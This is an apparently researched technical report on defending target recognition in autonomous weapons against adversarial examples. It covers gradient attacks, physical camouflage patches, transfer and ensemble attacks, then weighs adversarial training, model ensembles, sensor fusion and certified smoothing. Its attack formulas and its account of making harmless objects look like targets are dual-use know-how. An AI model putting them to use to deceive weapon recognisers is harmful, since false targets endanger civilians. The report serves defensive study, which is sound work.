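# Defending target recognition in autonomous weapons against adversarial attack: adversarial training, ensembles and multiple sensors

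## How weapons recognise targets and how recognition is attacked

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the use of software to find objects in sensor data and assign them to classes such as "tank" or "truck". *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020), a paper on a Lockheed Martin image-analysis system, traces ATR to efforts to pick out enemy aircraft in radar data during the Second World War. It is now used for weapons targeting, reconnaissance and navigation. Modern target recognisers are mostly neural networks that learn from labelled examples. Someone who alters the input in the right way can make these networks give a wrong answer, sometimes with a change too slight for a person to notice. Of the many remedies engineers have proposed, the three most common are training on attacked examples, combining several models, and combining several kinds of sensor.

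The weakness matters most where no person checks the system's identification of a target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and strikes targets without human intervention after someone activates it. The weapon strikes when sensor readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The definition includes weapons without AI, such as landmines. Most autonomous weapons in use attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, and a human operator supervises almost all of them. The ICRC also reports that the limits on where such weapons operate and what they may strike are loosening. As they loosen, it matters more whether software can tell a tank from a lorry among trees and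 houses.

### One engagement, from sensor to strike

Suppose a munition circles over a road looking for armoured vehicles. Its sensor first turns incoming radiation into an array of numbers, and what they measure depends on the type of sensor.

| Sensor | What it measures | What limits it | What a physical attacker has to alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-light camera | Light that surfaces reflect | Darkness, fog, smoke | The colour or pattern of a surface |
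| Thermal infrared camera | Heat radiation that surfaces emit | Weak contrast when object and background are equally warm | How warm a surface appears |
| Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) | Radar echoes collected along a flight path | Grainy noise, geometric distortion, radio interference | The position or strength of scatterers, the points and surfaces that return strong echoes |
| Lidar | The time laser pulses take to return, which gives distances to a cloud of points | Fog, dust, few points on distant objects | The object's shape, or the returning pulses |

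*Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) cites studies of ATR for missile seekers that use infrared and lidar. SAR works at night and in nearly all weather. But Zhou, Liu and colleagues explain in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) that even a small change in the angle between radar and vehicle can change which scatterers dominate, so the same tank can produce quite different images on two passes.

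The next steps are detection and classification. A classifier takes an image that already shows one object and returns a class. A detector takes a whole scene and returns a box (position, width and height), a class label and usually a confidence score for each object. Some detectors also give an "objectness" score, an estimate of whether the box contains any object at all. Many produce overlapping boxes and then delete the duplicates. SAR engineers have traditionally split the work differently. In 1993 Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, proposed an architecture that first discards empty background, then separates likely targets from clutter, and finally classifies what remains.

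Much of the research on synthetic aperture radar (SAR) relies on MSTAR, an American set of small radar images cropped around single vehicles. A defence that succeeds on MSTAR therefore protects only the last step of the recognition chain, which assumes that the vehicle has already been found.

After detecting an object, the software tracks it by linking its bounding boxes in successive frames and estimating where it will be next. A designer can require consistent detections in several frames before the software confirms a track, so an attack that works in only one frame may achieve nothing. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) adds that the detector and the object usually move relative to each other, so the attacker's pattern has to keep working over a range of distances and angles.

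In the last step, the weapon compares the track with its target profile, a confidence threshold, and limits of area and time, then either strikes or aborts. Raising the threshold reduces false targets but increases missed ones, so the choice of threshold also determines who bears the errors. According to the ICRC, operators of the defensive guns and interceptors that protect ships and vehicles can cancel or suspend an attack. Where nobody can do so, a mistake made in the first steps carries through to the last. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) describes this problem in cars and robots, where the output of perception feeds planning and control with little human oversight, and later stages can amplify or dampen an error.

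### Why small changes can move the answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, treat the attacker's task as an optimisation problem under a constraint. In its usual form it reads:

maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

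Here x is the original input, y its correct label and f the model. The loss L measures how far the model's output is from y. The attacker keeps the model fixed and looks for the altered input x′ with the largest loss within a distance ε of x. Researchers call ε the perturbation budget and often measure it as the largest change to any single pixel value. Training instead keeps the images fixed and adjusts the model to lower the loss.

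A tiny budget can be enough partly because many small changes add up. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels contains about 1.2 million numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that the smallest permitted change to any one of them shifts the model's raw score for "truck" by a hundred-thousandth of a point. If the changes go up and down at random, they nearly cancel, and the score moves by about a hundredth of a point. If every change lowers the score, they add up to about twelve points, which is enough to turn near-certainty that the object is a truck into near-certainty that it is something else. The attacker finds the right direction for each number from the gradient, which training also uses to adjust the model.

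This reasoning treats the network as linear, which is roughly right only close to the original image. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, therefore takes many small steps. It recomputes the gradient after each step and, if the image has moved outside the perturbation budget, pulls it back inside.

Another possible explanation, according to NIST (2025), the American standards institute, is that models learn to rely on "non-robust features", patterns that do not match what people perceive in an image. Such a pattern may predict the label well in the training data and still be easy to erase or forge. The two explanations are compatible, and neither points to a simple fix.

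An attacker can target more than one of a detector's scores. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, sort attacks by outcome. Lowering the objectness or class scores makes the detector miss an object, and raising them makes it report objects that are not there. Shifting weight from one class to another keeps the bounding box in place but gives it the wrong label.

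### What the attacker can touch and what the attacker knows

In a digital attack, someone changes the data inside the system after the sensor has recorded it. To do this to a weapon, an enemy must first break into its software or data link, and an enemy with that much access could also interfere with the weapon in other ways. In a physical attack, someone changes the object or scene that the sensor observes. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack*, a study of how the laws of war apply to such countermeasures, points out that a physical attack requires no access to the weapon.

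Physical attacks are harder to carry out because light, distance, viewing angle and the limits of printing all degrade the pattern. The usual form is the adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern that makes a recogniser miss or mislabel what is near it. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) notes that flat patches work only from certain viewpoints, but a pattern covering a vehicle's whole surface can work from many. Kwik's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* pictures a T-shirt that hides its wearer from a person detector as long as the pattern is in full view. A patch covers a limited area, but it can change the pixels inside that area as much as paint permits, which is more than the formula allows. A defence built for faint changes across a whole image may therefore offer little protection against it.

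Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker has no such access. Many black-box methods involve sending the model hundreds of inputs and observing its outputs, which is possible with an online service but not with a munition in flight. The remaining option is transfer, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, builds a white-box attack on it, and relies on the tendency of different models to make the same mistakes. Alhajjar, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a chapter written for a NATO air-power centre, regards transfer as a way to approximate a white-box attack, and warns that a military opponent will have the time and ability to prepare one. An enemy who recovers an unexploded munition might get even closer to full knowledge of the model.

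White-box tests are therefore more realistic than they look, and they show how bad the worst case is. NIST also asks for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. Many defences have withstood standard attacks but failed against adaptive ones.

### Missed targets and false targets

An attack can make a weapon fail to recognise a target such as a tank (a false negative), so that its owner loses a munition or an opportunity. It can also make the weapon mistake something else for a target (a false positive), and the weapon may then strike a bus, a farmhouse or the owner's own troops.

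Kwik gives several reasons why an enemy might want false positives. The enemy may want the weapon to attack its owner's forces, or to kill civilians so that its owner takes the blame. Or the enemy may only want the weapon to waste its shots, and not care whether it hits a tree or a bus. This last case is the most troubling, because it endangers civilians even though nobody set out to harm them, and because it is easier to cause any error than a specific one.

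In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022), classifiers mostly mistook attacked radar images of the D7 bulldozer, from the MSTAR dataset, for one of three military vehicles: the ZIL131 truck, the ZSU234 anti-aircraft gun or the T62 tank. The same confusions appeared across different attacks and models. This suggests that some harmless objects are easier than others to mistake for military targets, and that the errors depend on the objects and the data as much as on the particular network. These were classifier tests on cropped images, so they do not show that a strike on a bulldozer is likely.

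False positives matter most to the people who may be hit, and they are also the errors that the law addresses most directly. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, put the duty to distinguish combatants from civilians first among their legal concerns about autonomous weapons.

Research has concentrated on attacks that hide objects from recognition. Of the 23 attack papers that Nguyen and colleagues tabulate, 11 test whether objects can be made to vanish, 6 test wrong labels and only 3 test invented objects. Six accept any error. The three papers that tested attacks in the physical world tested only vanishing. Military work has a similar focus. For example, *VFACamou* (2026) designs clothing to hide soldiers from drones. This focus may partly be a habit from computer security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) observes that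 the defenders of a malware filter may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. With a weapon, the main concern is nearly the reverse, that harmless objects will be mistaken for targets. A defence can look strong in this literature even though nobody has measured whether it keeps civilian vehicles from being mistaken for targets.

### Camouflage, jamming and ordinary failure

Deceiving the enemy's sensors is much older than neural networks. Kwik compares adversarial examples with smokescreens against laser-guided bombs, thermal camouflage against infrared cameras and jamming against radar. These older methods interfere with something the sensor needs, such as a clear line of sight or a clean signal. A decoy works by resembling a target, and a good one would fool a human observer too. An adversarial example exploits what the model has learned from its data, so it can change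 the model's output without obstructing the sensor, and a person looking at the same image may notice nothing wrong. These methods can overlap. *VFACamou* describes a pattern meant to deceive both human eyes and neural networks, and an army could easily put an adversarial pattern on a decoy.

Target recognisers also fail without enemy interference. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a 2020 sales demonstration of an algorithm that was supposed to tell military from civilian vehicles. In the video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Zhou and colleagues report that SAR models that do well under their training conditions often do worse when the viewing angle or the vehicle's configuration changes.

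Ordinary failure and attack need different tests. Unfamiliar weather or terrain causes errors at some average rate, which a large and varied trial can estimate. An attacker looks for the worst input they can produce, and a model with a low average error rate can still fail badly on that input. But defences against adversarial examples will not fix a recogniser that confuses people with trees on a clear day.

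### Three defences, and evidence from stand-ins

Adversarial training generates attacked inputs while the model is learning and trains it to label them correctly. An ensemble averages the outputs of several models, or takes a vote among them, in the hope that an attack that fools one will not fool the rest. Sensor fusion combines data or decisions from different kinds of sensor. This can help because paint that alters a camera image may not alter a radar image. Shaza Arif, writing in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, recommends independent types of sensor so that an attack on one channel does not disable the whole system. NIST is more cautious about models that combine several types of data, because some studies found them more resilient but in others, attacks on every type at once fooled them.

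Evidence on these defences comes from mathematical theory, laboratory tests on radar and camera images, re-tests by attackers who know the defence, experiments with several sensors, outdoor trials, official test programmes and reports from war. The theory can provide guarantees, but only under stated assumptions. The closer the evidence is to combat, the less of it its owners tend to publish. Almost everything that outsiders can check concerns a stand-in for a weapon's own data or recognition system, such as a public radar dataset, drone footage of city streets or the vision system of a car.

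Secrecy is one cause, and the scarcity of data is another. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues from European defence firms and research institutes measured how far civilian material can make up for the shortage. They ran eight families of public detectors on 3,316 video frames of people and vehicles, including T-72 tanks and BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicles, filmed at military and test sites in France and Norway. Only the project partners hold these recordings, so no public model could have trained on them. The best detector came close to 30% average precision, a score that rewards finding objects and placing them correctly. Further training on VisDrone, a public set of drone footage from Chinese cities, improved results from the air and worsened them from the ground. The researchers merged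 tanks and civilian cars into a single class, "vehicle", which made the test easier than a weapon's task in one respect. They conclude that training on military data is still crucial.

The detectors in that study performed much worse on military scenes than on civilian ones even though no one attacked them, so there is little reason to expect a measured gain in robustness to carry over intact. Zhou and colleagues judge that MSTAR, which holds 14,557 images of ten types of vehicle from the 1990s, is close to saturation because recent models score so high on it, and that it may no longer reflect real conditions. A newer Chinese set, ATRNet-STAR, has 194,324 images of 40 types, but most published work on attack and defence predates it.

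Cost also limits the evidence. Nguyen and colleagues call real-world evaluation of attacks and defences exceptionally costly, and researchers often use simulators or scale models instead. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), researchers developed a camouflage pattern in a driving simulator and then tested it on a 1:18 scale toy car. The pattern was less effective outside the simulator, which they attributed mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. Using a full-sized vehicle and a moving sensor would introduce further differences, which could favour either the attacker or the defender, because distance may obscure both the attacker's pattern and the details the recogniser depends on.

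## What theory says each defence can guarantee

Theory is the only kind of evidence on these defences that outsiders can check completely, because checking a proof requires no test range or secret footage. But a proof relies on assumptions about what the attacker may change and how the data behave. Its usefulness to a weapon's designer depends on whether an enemy in the field would stay within those assumptions.

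### Adversarial training and the attacks it covers

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, with one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and the image x, label y and loss L are as before. The attacker adds a change δ from a set S of permitted changes, usually all those that alter no pixel by more than the budget ε. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training except that the loss is computed on the worst permitted version of each image.

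If training could push this average close to zero, hardly any image would have a permitted change that fools the model. The guarantee would cover every attack inside S, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. But nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with PGD. One step of PGD is:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ]

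Here x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the altered image after t steps. The gradient ∇ₓL gives how fast the loss rises with each pixel's value, and the sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. The step size α sets how much each pixel's value changes per step. The projection Π returns any pixel outside the budget to its limit.

The training loop runs as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of labelled training images.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
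3. Hold the model fixed and apply the PGD update several times. For CIFAR-10, a public set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using their original correct labels.
5. Adjust θ slightly to lower that loss, and start again with a new batch.

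With seven attack steps for every adjustment, the loop needs roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. The justification for step 5 comes from Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, which says that the direction that lowers the loss at the worst-case input also lowers the whole nested objective. The theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

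Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, use the same objective and update for SAR target recognition, with a perturbation budget of ε = 8/255 on pixel values between 0 and 1. They say they use this budget because it is common in robustness research and because it keeps the perturbation hard to notice but strong enough for a test. They do not base it on a measurement of what an enemy could do to a vehicle's radar echoes.

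Because PGD only approximates the inner maximum, a model that withstands it may still be fooled by a stronger attack within the same budget. Mądry and colleagues looked for signs of this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The losses it reached clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no gradient-based attack will do much better, which is a reasonable inference but not a proof. They also found that, at the larger budgets, networks trained against a weaker inner attack, a single large step, learned to handle that step but had no robustness against PGD.

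The set S itself is the more serious limit. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that protection against one kind of change can rule out protection against another. They use a toy problem from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018). Each input has one strong feature, which usually agrees with the label, and many weak features, which are barely informative individually but almost always give the right label when averaged. A classifier that relies on the strong feature withstands faint changes spread over the whole input, because they are too small to flip that feature, but one large change to it defeats the classifier. A classifier that relies on the average of the weak features withstands the single large change but fails against the faint, widespread ones. Tramèr and Boneh prove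 that, averaged over the two attacks, no classifier for this problem does better than random guessing.

They caution that real data are far more complicated than the toy problem. The conflict was milder on two public image datasets, where training against several kinds of attack at once usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training against each one alone. Still, the two attacks in the toy problem resemble faint noise and a small, bold patch, and an enemy who can paint a target has no reason to prefer the faint kind.

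Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested attacks outside S. They trained face recognisers against faint changes, then attacked them with patterned spectacle frames that covered 6.5% of the image. Against the stronger versions of this attack, the best model was right less than 40% of the time, although such models did much better against the faint changes they had trained on. They then changed the inner maximisation so that the attacker places a small rectangle anywhere in the image and fills it with any pattern. Models trained this way were far better at resisting both the frames and stickers on road signs. The attacks were simulated digitally, without printing or changes of viewpoint. The results suggest that the loop works, and that the hard part for a weapon's developer is predicting what an enemy will do to its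 vehicles.

### The price in accuracy and data

The best-known argument that robustness reduces accuracy on clean, unattacked inputs uses the same toy problem. Tsipras and colleagues set the strong feature to match the label on 95% of inputs. On the other 5%, it contradicts the weak features, which together are almost always right. A classifier with 99% accuracy errs on 1% of all inputs, so it can err on at most a fifth of that 5%. On the remaining four-fifths, it must follow the weak features.

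Now suppose an attacker shifts every weak feature slightly, so that together they point to the wrong class. In 95% of all inputs, the weak features now contradict a correct strong feature, and the classifier still follows the weak features at least four times in five. It therefore labels at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of the attacked inputs correctly. More training data would not help, because the conflict lies in the data themselves. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. In this example, it loses four points of clean accuracy and gains at least 76 points of robust accuracy.

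Networks trained on photographs have lost more clean accuracy and gained less robustness. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network reached 95.2% after ordinary training. After adversarial training it reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under PGD. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts. Natural error covers the inputs that a model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error covers the inputs that it gets right but that lie within the permitted perturbation of its decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes. For the adversarially trained network, natural error is 12.7% and boundary error at least 41.5%, so most of the failures come from images that the network recognises correctly until someone alters them. Adversarial training also reduced clean accuracy on simulated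 radar images, from 89.6% to 87.1%, in Goodwin, Brown and colleagues' *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition* (2018).

Several theorists deny that robustness must reduce accuracy. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that the two conflict only if classes overlap or nearly touch, and they measured how far apart real classes lie. In the CIFAR-10 training set, any two images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks are usually limited to changing each pixel value by at most 0.031, so the regions an attacker can reach from two such images do not meet, and a boundary can pass between them. Yang and colleagues prove that, when classes are separated in this way, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member is both robust and accurate.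 Building it exactly would require every possible member of each class, but a training set holds only a sample, so the theorem shows that such a classifier exists without showing how to find it. The measurements also come from four public datasets of digits and everyday objects, and do not establish that the same gap separates a lorry from a missile launcher on the same chassis.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, reach a similar conclusion, that a small attack budget ε moves the best classifier's boundary only a little. They compare the boundary of the best possible ordinary classifier with that of the best classifier under attack, for two classes and with no limit on how complex a classifier can be. The two boundaries are at most a constant times ε apart where the ordinary boundary is smooth, and at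 most a constant times √ε apart where it has corners. They contrast this with earlier work by Nakkiran, who found a severe conflict when only simple, linear classifiers are available and attributed it to their simplicity.

Theorists disagree about whether adversarial training must reduce clean accuracy, partly because they assume different kinds of data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, except in one special case, adversarial training on overlapping bell-shaped classes leaves a fixed loss of clean accuracy even with unlimited data. When classes are well separated, the loss comes from training methods and a shortage of examples.

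For weapons, the shortage of examples may matter more. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study two classes that form bell-shaped clouds in a space of d dimensions, where d is the number of values in an image. They choose the spread of the clouds so that one labelled example is enough for 99% accuracy on clean inputs. With any learning algorithm, accuracy under attack then requires more examples, by a factor that grows roughly with √d. For a radar image of 128 by 128 pixels, √d is 128. Data that are nearly black and white are an exception, because rounding each pixel to black or white removes small changes. Grainy grey radar images have no obvious threshold for such rounding.

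*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) gives a harsher result. It constructs a problem in which one tiny number in each input reveals the label. The other numbers are large and also determine the label, but through an arbitrary rule that a learner can only memorise case by case. An ordinary learner uses the tiny number and is always right. An attacker can erase that number, so a robust learner has to know the rule. With at least 64 possible cases for every training example, robust accuracy averages less than 51%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists. The amount of data that would suffice grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, d. The finite-data result of Morris and colleagues has a similar limitation. It assumes roughly ε⁻²ᵈ examples, which is 10²⁰ for ε = 0.1 and an "image" of only ten numbers.

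Results on real images are better than these worst cases. Prach and Lampert found that larger training sets reliably improved robustness on three public datasets, and they note that human vision is usually both accurate and robust. Unlabelled images can also help, according to the summary of remedies in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026). An army may have many hours of unlabelled sensor recordings, but few of them will show an enemy's newest vehicle. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training with very few examples can raise accuracy on clean images, most clearly on handwritten digits, and that it lowers this accuracy only as the dataset grows. A developer working with a small military dataset might therefore see no loss on clean images and wrongly conclude that robustness does not reduce accuracy.

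### Voting among models

An ensemble's appeal rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose an attack fools each of three models with probability p, and the models fail independently. The vote goes wrong if exactly two fail or all three do:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

At p = 30%, the formula gives an error rate of 18.9% + 2.7% = 21.6%, lower than any single model's 30%. If all three models share the same weakness, they fail on the same inputs and the vote is wrong 30% of the time, the same as a single model. At p = 60%, voting raises the error rate to 64.8% even if the models fail independently, because the majority is now usually wrong.

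*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if models fail independently and an attack fools each of them less than half the time, the failure rate of their vote falls exponentially as more models are added. Shared weaknesses limit how far the failure rate can fall. In the table, the "partly shared" row assumes that 20% of attacked inputs fool every model and that each model's remaining failures are independent.

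| How the attack affects each model | Vote of 3 wrong | Vote of 11 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fools it 30% of the time, independently | 21.6% | 7.8% |
| Fools it 30% of the time, partly shared | 23.4% | 20.1% |
| Fools it 30% of the time, always on the same inputs | 30% | 30% |
| Fools it 60% of the time, independently | 64.8% | 75.3% |

Partial sharing makes little difference in an ensemble of three members, but with eleven it cancels most of the benefit, and adding more members would never bring the rate below 20%.

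Another guarantee needs no probabilities. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, for models of any kind with discrete outputs, if more than half of the members each keep the right answer for every input within the budget, the vote does too. This guarantee only carries over robustness that the members already have. Tramèr and Boneh warn that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to a different kind of change, may be robust to neither kind.

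The case for ensembles of ordinary models therefore depends on independence, which there is good reason to doubt because models trained for the same task learn from the same kind of data. In the toy problem, any accurate classifier relies on the weak features, so an attack that shifts those features works on all of them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) extends the argument to photographs. Brittle features are properties of the data, so even models trained on separate samples tend to learn similar ones. In the paper's experiments, attacks transferred most readily to the network designs that learned these features best.

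Geometric measurements support this account. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found that the changes that fool a model fill a space of about 25 dimensions around an input, and that two different models share a significant part of this space. They also found that the models' decision boundaries were close together in every direction they measured. According to a review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the average distance between two models' boundaries is smaller than the distance from an input to either boundary, even after adversarial training. A change that moves an image across one model's boundary has therefore usually moved it most of the way to the other's.

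Using models with different architectures helps less than one might expect. *Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) compared PGD's changes to an image when attacking two quite different networks. The cosine similarity between the changes was 0.83 to 0.97, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and unrelated directions in a space this large score close to 0. These figures are only indicative, because each comparison used a single photograph and the system under test switched at random between models instead of combining their answers.

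An attacker who knows all the members need not rely on transfer. The attacker can treat the ensemble as one large model and search for the input that raises the loss of its average output:

maximise L( (f₁(x′) + f₂(x′) + f₃(x′)) / 3, y ) over all x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

PGD works as before, using a gradient that combines those of the three members. If the ensemble takes a vote, the output jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient, but the attacker can target the average of the members' outputs instead and then check whether the vote changes too.

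How much a three-member ensemble gains from diversity depends on the angles between its members' gradients. Suppose the members' scores for the correct class are equally sensitive to small changes in the image. If each pair of gradients has a cosine similarity of 0.9, the average score is 97% as sensitive as a single member's (√(2.8/3)), so the ensemble gains almost nothing. If the gradients are at right angles to one another, the figure is 58% (1/√3), and the attacker needs about 1.7 times the budget for the same effect. This gain is real but limited for three models, and it holds only near the original image. It also requires more diversity than ordinary training produces. Researchers have designed special training to produce it, but attackers have since broken several of the resulting ensembles.

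Ensembles are more likely to work against an enemy who has no access to the model, provided their members have had adversarial training. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes earlier findings that attacks built on ordinary networks do not transfer to adversarially trained ones. Mądry and colleagues found similar results on CIFAR-10. Seven-step attacks built on an ordinary copy of their network left the adversarially trained version at 86.0% accuracy, barely below its clean score. But a capable opponent would train the copy adversarially too, and attacks built on such a copy reduced accuracy to 64.2%. Direct white-box attacks reduced it to 50.0%.

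### Early and late fusion of sensors

Different kinds of sensor offer a more physical source of independence, but how much of it remains depends on where the system combines the sensors' information. In early fusion, a single network receives the raw data from all the sensors, or features computed from that data, and produces one answer. In late fusion, each sensor has its own recogniser, and a rule combines the recognisers' decisions.

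Early fusion can use relationships between the sensors, for example whether a warm patch in the infrared image coincides with a strong radar echo. But ordinary training does not make the network balance the sensors' influence. Suppose the camera features can move its final score by ten points and the radar features by only three. An attacker who controls the camera features can then decide the answer whatever the radar records. A designer can guard against this in the min-max objective by letting S contain any change to one sensor's data at a time. With only two sensors, however, no training can resolve every conflict between them. If the camera indicates a bus and the radar a tank, and an enemy may have deceived either one, the data do not show which is correct, so the system can only fall back on a default.

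Late fusion needs an explicit rule for what to do when the sensors disagree. Suppose an attack makes sensor A miss a target 90% of the time, while sensor B misses it 10% of the time, independently of A. If the system needs only one detection, it misses the target only when both sensors do, which happens 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the time. If it needs both, it detects the target only 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time and misses it the other 91%.

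For false targets, the advantage shifts to "both must agree". Suppose an attack makes A report a harmless object as a target 90% of the time, while B does so 5% of the time. Under "either suffices", the system reports a false target unless both sensors are right, so it does so 1 − 0.1 × 0.95 = 90.5% of the time. Under "both must agree", it does so 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% of the time. The table also gives the rates without an attack, when A performs as well as B, and the rates for a rule that requires two of three sensors to agree, with the third sensor equal to B.

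| Rule | Missed, no attack | Missed, A attacked | False target, no attack | False target, A attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Either A or B suffices | 1% | 9% | 9.75% | 90.5% |
| Both A and B must agree | 19% | 91% | 0.25% | 4.5% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 17.2% | 0.73% | 8.8% |

Reporting a target when either sensor detects one therefore stops an enemy from hiding vehicles by defeating a single sensor, but it makes false targets easier to create. If both sensors must agree, false targets are harder to create, but an enemy can hide a vehicle by defeating just one sensor. When an attack on sensor A succeeds, the better rule for each kind of error does only slightly better than sensor B would alone. A majority vote among three sensors avoids both weaknesses unless an enemy deceives two sensors at once, but it requires an additional sensor.

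Harmless objects usually outnumber targets. On a road with 200 civilian vehicles and no attacker, these rates would produce an average of 19.5 false targets under "either suffices" and 0.5 under "both must agree". A designer who puts the protection of civilians first would choose "both must agree" and accept that the enemy can hide more easily. A commander under attack by tanks might prefer "either suffices".

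These figures depend little on whether the two sensors' errors are independent. "Either suffices" can never miss more targets than B does alone, so correlated errors could raise the 9% only to 10%. Similarly, the 4.5% of false targets could rise only to 5%. The figures depend more on the assumption that the attack doesn't change B's own error rate. If the same measure also raises B's misses from 10% to 50%, "either suffices" misses 45% of targets when errors are independent and up to 50% when they are not. Smoke can degrade a camera and a lidar together, and a heated metal decoy can present the right shape, temperature and radar echo at once.

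Attackers can also choose which error to cause. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) surveys physical attacks on the sensors of self-driving cars. It describes ways to hide objects from cameras, radar, lidar and ultrasonic sensors, and ways to make each of them detect false objects. Many of these attacks work only at short range or against slow vehicles, so they are a poor guide to what would succeed against a munition. But they show that none of the four types of sensor is inherently immune to either error, so a designer must still choose a rule whichever type is used.

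### What certified defences prove

Nothing described so far rules out an attack that the defender failed to anticipate. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer for a given input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that robustness measured in tests can fail against a stronger attack, while certificates are rigorous but often conservative. Because of this conservatism, an input without a certificate may still be safe.

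Randomized smoothing is the certification method that applies most widely, because it works with any classifier f. It adds random noise to the image many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Formally, the smoothed classifier h returns

h(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + η) = c )

where η is bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. Let p₁ be the probability of the most common class and p₂ that of the runner-up. As Prach and Lampert state the result, no change smaller than the following radius can alter the answer:

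R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard bell curve's cumulative distribution, and it converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The proof relies on the large overlap between the noisy copies of an image and those of a slightly altered image. Because of this overlap, each class's share of the votes can differ by only a limited amount between the two images, whatever f does. If the leading class is far enough ahead on the original image, it also wins on the altered one.

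For σ = 0.25, p₁ = 90% and p₂ = 10%, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32, with pixel values between 0 and 1. This is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. If the change is spread evenly over a radar image of 128 by 128 pixels, each pixel can change by 0.0025, less than one step on a scale of 256 grey levels. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes the image by a distance of 1, which is outside the certificate. Doing the same to a patch of 20 by 20 pixels changes it by a distance of 20, more than sixty times the radius.

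More noise enlarges the radius but also obscures the target, which for a distant vehicle may cover only a few dozen pixels. The method is also slow, usually requiring several thousand classifications per image according to Prach and Lampert. At 30 frames a second, even 1,000 copies per frame mean 30,000 classifications every second, on a computer that must fit inside the weapon. And because sampling only estimates p₁ and p₂, the certificate holds only with high probability.

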